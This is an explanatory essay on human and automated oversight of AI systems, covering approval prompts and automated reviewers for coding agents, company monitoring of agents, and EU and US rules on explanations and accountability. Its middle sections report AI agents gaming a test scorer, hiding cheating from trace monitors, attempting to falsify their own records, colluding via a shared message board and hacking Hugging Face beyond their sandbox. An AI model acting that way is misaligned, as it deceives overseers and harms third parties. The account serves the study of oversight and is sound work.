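The approval prompts that coding agents show programmers are often hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

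Surveys suggest that many programmers know their attention is limited. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Also, 42% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The difference remained after adjustment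 for how often and how long they had used agents. Warning developers about the risks may therefore do little to make them read approval prompts.

### A second model as the reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode sends most commands to a second model for review instead of to the user. The agent can read files and edit them within the project without review. For other actions, the second model checks whether the user authorised the action and how much damage it could do, then allows or blocks it. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

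The automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's reasons for them. Anthropic withholds the reasons because a persuasive justification could sway the reviewer. In its tests, the reviewer did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the results of earlier commands, though the tests didn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the results. This is a rare case in which a designer tested whether a reviewer should receive explanations and decided to withhold them.

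Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On a separate set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action.

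OpenAI's equivalent for Codex reviews only actions that would reach outside a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The reviewer checked 720 and denied seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. In artificial tests of overeager behaviour, the reviewer caught 90.3% of the actions it should have denied.

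The table gives a rough comparison for a hypothetical 10,000 agent requests that need approval, of which 10 are harmful. It uses the catch rate from Anthropic's experiment for the user and the rates from Anthropic's sets of 52 and 10,000 real actions for the reviewer. It also assumes that three in seven blocks lead to a question for the user, as in OpenAI's example.

| Out of 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful | User approves each one | Second model reviews each one |
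|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Harmful actions that run | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Harmless actions blocked | Unknown | 40 |
| Questions the user must answer | 10,000 | About 21 |

Only about one block in six would be correct, a positive predictive value close to that of Duke's sepsis alerts. But a false alarm here usually makes the agent try again and doesn't take up a person's attention. There could be more than 40 false alarms if many of Anthropic's 10,000 actions would never have needed approval.

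Having the user check everything as well would add little. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). Testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%.

### When the reviewer doesn't know what the user meant

The reviewer performs much worse when requests are vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Across the tasks, the three reviewers approved 54% to 93% of actions that exceeded the intended limits and blocked 10% to 37% of permitted ones.

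These may not all have been the reviewers' mistakes, because 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. More powerful models did not reliably do better. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers approved only 8% to 26% of the same 132 actions and blocked 2% to 3% of permitted ones. With the rules added, the agents also proposed no excessive actions in 384 new attempts at the tasks.

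A programmer may prevent more harm by stating the agent's limits in one clear sentence at the start than by answering a hundred approval prompts later. But the researchers took their rules from the benchmark's answer key, whereas real users will forget some limits. Unlike the automated reviewer, a user who reads a prompt can still notice a violation of a rule they never thought to write down.

A reviewer can also lack information about what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a reviewer that first runs each command in a sandbox, examines the effects and undoes them if it blocks the command. Harm occurred in 6.7% of risky test tasks with this reviewer, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems.

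Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

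### A model that finds faults for a person to judge

A model can also look for mistakes and explain them to a person, who decides what to do. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors hid bugs in ChatGPT's code and described them, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though they typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's criticisms to people's 63% of the time.

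CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, though no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews also included fewer nonexistent or trivial problems than CriticGPT's. These contractors commonly deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they were mostly filtering its output.

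The critic also worked outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the criticism substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without criticisms, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap is partly due to the critic's choice of which answers to question, and some contractors may have believed wrong criticisms. The code in the main experiments was short and lacked the connections between files that make large programs hard to review.

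OpenAI later judged CriticGPT unsuitable for practical use and built a reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. In their formula, a comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

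P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a wrong one wastes another ten. If the bug would take an hour to deal with later, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would take only ten minutes, the chance must be at least 75%.

At OpenAI, the reviewer checks every pull request, which is a set of changes a developer proposes to add to shared code. Developers changed the code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments overall, with rates of 53% for code written by people and 46% for code written entirely by Codex. The same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex code, so it might overlook its own mistakes, but developers may also be less attentive to comments on code they didn't write.

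Developers elsewhere have been less receptive. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Of the conversations started by an AI reviewer, 85% to 87% ended after its first comment. The adoption rates don't show whether developers rejected bad suggestions or ignored good ones. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers who answered a question about AI comments said they check whether the comments are valid.

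Meanwhile, human reviewers are writing fewer comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 level for pull requests without detectable AI use, and to 36% for those with it. This may be partly because software now catches some faults before people see them. But if reviewers are relying on an automated review that found no problems, they will miss whatever it missed, and OpenAI warns its users not to treat such a review as a guarantee.

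### Who answers for the damage

A programmer who approves a harmful command leaves a record of having agreed to it. On Sterz and colleagues' account, that programmer had the power to prevent the harm but may not have known the command was harmful, if the prompt showed only an obscure command. Blaming someone for one careless click among hundreds could also make them a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it.

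In auto mode, no person approved the command. The vendor built both the agent and the reviewer, wrote the default rules and chose the default mode. An employer can choose the mode for its staff and, according to OpenAI's documentation, companies can replace part of the reviewer's policy. The user wrote the request, which can decide the outcome. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the reviewer can approve high-risk actions that the user has sufficiently authorised. A Codex user can also approve one retry of a denied action, although the reviewer may refuse again.

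The vendors' announcements of these reviewers don't say who would pay for damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the reviewer may allow some risky actions and recommends using the mode in isolated environments. Anthropic also tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is sensible but hard to follow in a mode designed to run for hours without the user, because users get no prompt when the reviewer wrongly allows an action.

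It would be reasonable to hold the vendor responsible when its reviewer allows an action the user clearly prohibited. Blame is harder to assign for the colleague's deleted files in Yang et al.'s example, because the user never mentioned ownership and the agent never asked. To settle either case, an employer would need a record of the request, the command and the reviewer's decision. Only 20% of the developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

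## AI companies monitoring their own agents

AI companies also run agents for their own purposes, such as writing code, doing research and testing new models' abilities. No customer watches these agents, so the company must monitor them itself. Much of this monitoring is part of AI control, which means designing a system to prevent serious harm even if its model is misaligned (pursues aims its developers did not intend).

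In most proposals, an automated monitor reads an agent's actions, its reasoning trace (the text it produces while working towards an answer or action), or both, and sends suspicious cases to oversight staff. Someone then has the authority to stop the run. Kaiser's remote nurses screen alerts in a similar way, but an agent can do a lot of damage while the staff are still reading.

### What the companies disclose

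OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring that run before people respond: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. By October, the system covered every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

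In its August technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If staff can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

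Staff at OpenAI now need a good reason to let the agent continue. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which an alert, such as one from a hospital's software, changes nothing unless the recipient acts. False alarms can interrupt experiments and, if there are many, cause alert fatigue. The technical report does not give the share of pages that were false alarms.

Google DeepMind's documents are more general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes monitoring and access controls that limit harm even if a model is misaligned. The February 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* suggests automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first safeguard against deception. Neither document sets a time limit for responding to a flag. The mid-2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to prepare for pausing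 training if a model reached a dangerous level of ability, but it set no deadline for responding to a misbehaving agent. Judging by these documents alone, outsiders could hold only OpenAI to a stated response time.

Companies can also halt more than a single run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told the journalist Alex Heath about misalignment in unreleased models. According to Heath's report, which appears on the blog thezvi, OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. An on-call engineer can stop an evaluation, but decisions like these probably need an executive.

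### Reasoning traces as explanations

An agent writes its reasoning trace as it works, whereas a heatmap is produced after the prediction it explains. A monitor may therefore be able to read an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, but the trace can leave out what led to the answer.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic measured how often this happens. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and an honest trace would mention the hint. In these cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For hints stating that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

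In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of their traces. Training Claude to make more use of its reasoning on difficult problems at first increased the share of traces that mentioned the hints, but the share levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

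These models are old, and a multiple-choice question is a severe test because a model can take a hint without writing about it. A model can hardly plan a long series of actions, though, without working some of them out in text. The evaluation group METR (2025) used simple trace monitoring to detect and catalogue cheating in its own tests, and found that models knew the cheating went against users' intentions. OpenAI reviewed the traces of the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in and found that the traces were "highly explicit" about the agents' attempts to deceive the program that graded them.

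A monitor is also more likely to detect misbehavior when many agents take part. Suppose each agent's trace has a 25% chance of revealing a forbidden plan. If ten agents share the plan and their omissions are independent, the chance that at least one trace reveals it is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Copies of one model probably tend to omit the same things, so the real chance would be lower, but still much higher than with a single agent.

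Companies can make traces less informative by using them in training. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor caught much more cheating when it could read a model's trace as well as its actions. When they penalised the model in training for traces that revealed cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without writing about it. So a company that wants informative traces should be careful about using its monitor's verdicts as a training signal. This is difficult because the company will also want to train out whatever the monitor finds.

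Anthropic withholds the agent's reasons from its coding reviewer, which mainly has to judge what the user authorised. This is compatible with the finding that traces help, because a monitor looking for misalignment has a different task. It has to work out what the agent is trying to do, and a trace can reveal a plan to cheat if the agent wrote one down. A company could sensibly run both the reviewer and the monitor.

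Probes offer a check that doesn't depend on what the agent writes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating for reward, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so it has an interest in this result. Staff who receive a probe's alert would still need the agent's trace or actions to find out what it was doing.

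### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, in sandboxes without direct internet access. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure everything the models could do (OpenAI, 2026).

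According to the company's technical report, the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for other ways to pass, and many used a shared software store as an improvised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises what METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their traces was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents got into Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded private code.

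OpenAI had several warnings, both before the break-in and after it:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | None recorded in the technical report |
| 27 June | Security alert about agents scanning the research network | On-call responders | Traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
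| 5 July | Alert after heavy agent activity knocked out the software store | Incident responders | Took the store offline, made repairs and let security tests resume on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public report of a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Security alert about unusual account activity | Incident responders | Began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37 |

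The responders on 27 June received a signal and correctly identified its source. They even found the message board. Nothing in the report suggests that they lacked the authority to stop the run, but they failed to recognise that the behaviour was dangerous, perhaps because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers.

One team saw the message board in May and responders saw it in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not appreciate that it existed or why it mattered. The technical report doesn't identify the May team or explain whether it told anyone who could act. Kaiser's remote nurses guard against this kind of gap by checking that someone followed up.

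OpenAI already monitored traces, but it had concentrated on agents that wrote code for staff, not on training and testing. This choice had serious consequences. A safeguard that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking ability, but a monitor that only reads traces and alerts staff would not. The monitor would have to distinguish permitted attacks inside the sandbox from forbidden ones outside it, which is harder than detecting hacking in general. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November, still associates the research stage with sandboxing and internal use with close monitoring, but the company's other accounts make clear that it now monitors models at both stages.

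Hugging Face had no traces to read, but it noticed the attack and stopped it on its own systems. KQED reported that it did so days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing. Hugging Face had strong reasons to treat strange activity on its servers as hostile, and it controlled those servers. It still responded too late to protect its code. The attack ran from a Saturday to a Monday, and the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that severe alerts would now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Slow weekend alerts may therefore have delayed its response.

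### Would the new rules have worked?

OpenAI believes its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the traces were so explicit, but the company reached this conclusion after it knew what to look for. People inside OpenAI had also seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the breach, so an earlier page would have been useful only if it changed what the security team did.

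The rule about pausing may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring. On 27 June, the responders explained the alert by linking it to a test. Under the new rule, they would also have had to show that the agents were doing nothing wrong, or else pause the test, because an alert can be correct even when its source is known.

A time limit on responding to alerts could have reduced the harm on 19 July. OpenAI's responders took five hours and 34 minutes after the alert to begin stopping the test. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool, and took full control of an underlying machine. If staff had been notified within 30 minutes and had paused the test 30 minutes later, they would have acted by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. However, OpenAI wrote its rule for flags from trace monitors,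 and this alert came from a conventional security tool. Responders also need software that can stop every affected run at once, which OpenAI was still developing in August.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. But almost everything known about who received these signals comes from the company. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to examine only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, or see its technical report before publication.

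The outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Some agents had tried to falsify these records, but Greenblatt reports no successful change to the underlying source of the transcripts from the main week of the attack. The agents mostly wanted to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring about the July evidence, but an agent that did want to deceive people might be less candid in its reasoning.

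### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company knowingly developed its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, NPR, 2026).

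According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger infrastructure, institutions and people, making the company a "public nuisance" under state law. He also calls its safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. His complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to interfere with monitoring, and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

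OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

Pusateri is right that OpenAI is not the only company with this problem. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. But this doesn't answer the more specific complaint about OpenAI's conduct. If OpenAI knew of the other companies' incidents before July, they could even support Bonta's claim that the danger was foreseeable. The allegation that OpenAI acted knowingly is harder to assess, because the people who saw the early signs did not all have the same information,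 and the responders who let the test continue seem to have misunderstood the danger.

On Sterz and colleagues' account, it would be hard to put all the blame on any one of these people. The on-call responders had some power to intervene but did not understand what they had found. The May team knew about the message board weeks earlier but may have had no authority over the tests. Suing the company avoids choosing between them and treats OpenAI as responsible for how knowledge and power were divided. OpenAI's plan to define who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart suggests that these roles had not been clear enough. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

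### Evaluators inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would place evaluators inside the leading AI companies, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Amodei has an interest in the law's details because it would cover his company, though it would also constrain Anthropic.

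The investigation at OpenAI was a brief version of this arrangement. Three outside researchers worked on the company's premises for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. They arrived after the attack, and the company had to agree to the scope of their work. The Decoder reported that METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

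A permanent evaluator could do more. An evaluator whose job did not depend on finishing the tests would have had less reason to dismiss the message board after seeing it in May. With access to every team, the evaluator might also have connected the May observation with the June alert. But access alone would not let the evaluator stop a run. A government order to block training could take days or weeks to obtain, but the agents at OpenAI read hundreds of secrets within three hours of an alert. In such an emergency, the evaluator would need either the authority to pause the run or a way to immediately reach someone who has that authority and must respond.

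## Laws on who must be told and who must act

OpenAI wrote its own rules on who may pause a test and can change them. The European Union has put a similar division of work into law for decisions about loans, jobs and public benefits. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for the company that makes a system and the organisation that uses it.

### A refused loan under the AI Act

Suppose a woman in Germany asks a bank for a €5,000 loan. Software that the bank bought from another company gives her a low credit score, and a loan officer refuses the loan. In the Act's terms, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act lists both assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants as high-risk uses (Annex III), and a rejected job candidate would be in much the same position as the woman.

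Under Article 13, the provider must give the bank instructions covering the software's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and must make the score interpretable. Article 14 requires the provider to design the software so that people can oversee it effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the software's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Under Article 26, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must also tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her.

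Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* entitles the applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank, not the provider, must give her this explanation, even though it may know little about how the software works beyond what is in the instructions.

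These duties match Sterz and colleagues' conditions fairly well. The loan officer gets knowledge from the provider and power from the bank. But Article 26 doesn't stop the bank from paying its officers per case closed, which would give them a reason not to look closely. The applicant gets reasons but no power, because Article 86, unlike the Digital Services Act, gives her no way to have the decision reversed.

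### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before then, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who benefits | Start date for loan or hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and interpretable output (Article 13) | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
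| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | Deployer's overseers | 2 December 2027 |
| Competent overseers with authority; notice to the applicant (Article 26) | Deployer | Applicant | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation on request (Article 86) | Deployer | Applicant | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect yet |

The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Companies that follow these standards can presume they comply with the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

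The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply to loan software until December 2027. Even then, under the amended Article 111, the Act will cover operators of high-risk systems already on the market before that date, including any loan software in use today, only if the design later changes significantly. So the bank could probably refuse an applicant's request for an explanation under Article 86, although no ruling appears to have tested this.

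The exemption may last a long time. If one customer lawfully installed a model before the deadline, the provider can keep selling it to others afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no final date for those used by private banks and employers. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole" in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. The size of the loophole depends on what counts as a significant change. Lenders retrain their models as the economy changes, and if retraining counts, few systems will stay exempt for long.

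Parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned a few practices, including most software that infers employees' emotions at work. Deployers must also take steps to help their staff understand AI, but the Omnibus softened this duty, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

### When a score counts as the decision

For now, data protection law is more useful to the applicant. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and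 contest the decision.

A bank could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee give the final approval. The EU Court of Justice considered a similar problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

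The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't get an explanation from SCHUFA, which had the information, and the lender generally wouldn't have it.

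The court therefore considers how much the score influences the decision, even if a human signs it. This resembles the California judge's view that a medical director who merely pushes the button has not made Cigna's decision. But the court didn't say how strong the influence must be. A high rate of agreement between officers and the score is poor evidence on its own, as a high approval rate is for programmers. A better test would be whether officers look at other information about the applicant and whether it ever changes the result.

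### What counts as a meaningful explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too weak.

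The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, but it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. An applicant who learns that she would have been accepted without a recorded unpaid bill can check whether the bill was hers, whereas a heatmap gives a doctor no comparable fact to check.

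Companies can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling the method a trade secret. They must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can therefore check an explanation against material that the affected person never receives. In content moderation, outside bodies often have to work without such material.

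An applicant who is told accurately why she was refused can't tell from that explanation whether the model treats people from her district unfairly.

The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit gives applicants rights when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. An applicant can ask the lender for a clear explanation, put her own case, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. She doesn't have to show that the software decided alone. The reviewer works for the lender, though, as the doctor who decided van Terheyden's first appeal worked for Cigna. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026.

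### Enforcement so far

No authority has been able to enforce the postponed parts of the AI Act, but data protection authorities have enforced similar duties. In 2025 Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to give customers adequate reasons when they asked why their credit card applications had been refused. The company's software had rejected several applicants with good credit. The case shows that some people can tell from their own circumstances that a refusal looks wrong, and that a regulator will listen to them.

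New York City has a narrower law on hiring software, which it has enforced since 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city relied largely on complaints to enforce the law and had received only two in about two years. Candidates who never receive the notice have no reason to suspect that software was involved, so employers that don't send it are the least likely to face complaints.

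### Software that US regulators leave to the doctor

European law requires explanations and oversight in addition to its other requirements. In US medical device law, an explanation can instead help exempt a product from regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must work from medical information and support a professional's decision, and it must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations and not rely primarily on them.

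FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, gives the agency's current interpretation. It recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, inputs, method, data and test results in plain language, along with relevant facts about the patient, including any that are missing. The guidance is not binding, and developers can make a review possible in other ways.

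The exemption doesn't cover time-critical decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for such a review. A tool that estimates the risk of a heart attack over the coming years can qualify for lenient treatment, but the FDA will still regulate one that estimates the risk over the next 24 hours. On this reasoning, most sepsis and deterioration alerts should remain devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. Software that advises patients directly is a device however well it explains its advice, so only software that explains its advice to a professional can qualify for the exemption.

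The FDA says that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. But doctors can also be misled without time pressure. The clinicians in Jabbour's study were misled this way, although its X-ray model wouldn't have been exempt. So were the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, who could check the system's sources. The exemption depends on whether the software is intended to make a review possible. A developer may sometimes need to test whether users understand the display, but doesn't have to show that they catch errors.

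The 2026 guidance also relaxes the rules for software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is reasonable if there is only one such option, but if the software is wrong about that, the doctor sees no alternative on the screen. This kind of display misled more people in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment.

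### The physician as the responsible party

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors. Its 2024 policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, holds the physician ultimately responsible for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. A doctor should be able to explain why they followed the software's advice or departed from it.

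One advantage of this is that a patient always knows whom to complain about. Medical boards have no power over software companies, so they could hardly have made anyone else responsible. The policy is advice to the boards and doesn't prevent a court from holding a hospital or developer liable.

The FDA's exemption can put a doctor in a difficult position. The regulator may not have checked the software's accuracy because the doctor can review its reasoning, but the doctor is still responsible for the harm if that review fails. The AI Act places its duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the loan officer personally. A bank can still discipline an officer who approves a bad refusal, but doing so doesn't fulfil the bank's own duty to provide training, authority and support.

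### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that rules of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He found that the documents rarely cited evidence that people can do the job, and that most of the research suggests people can't. They tend to follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Green argues that explanations don't solve the problem, because they can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

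Green's second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. His main example is a 2016 decision by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, when sentencing. The court worried about the program's errors and biases, so it required written warnings and relied on judges' discretion. Green replies that there is no reason to show judges a score that can't change a sentence, and that a warning is weak protection if the score can change it. He argues that a court that doubted the program's accuracy should have kept it out until it improved.

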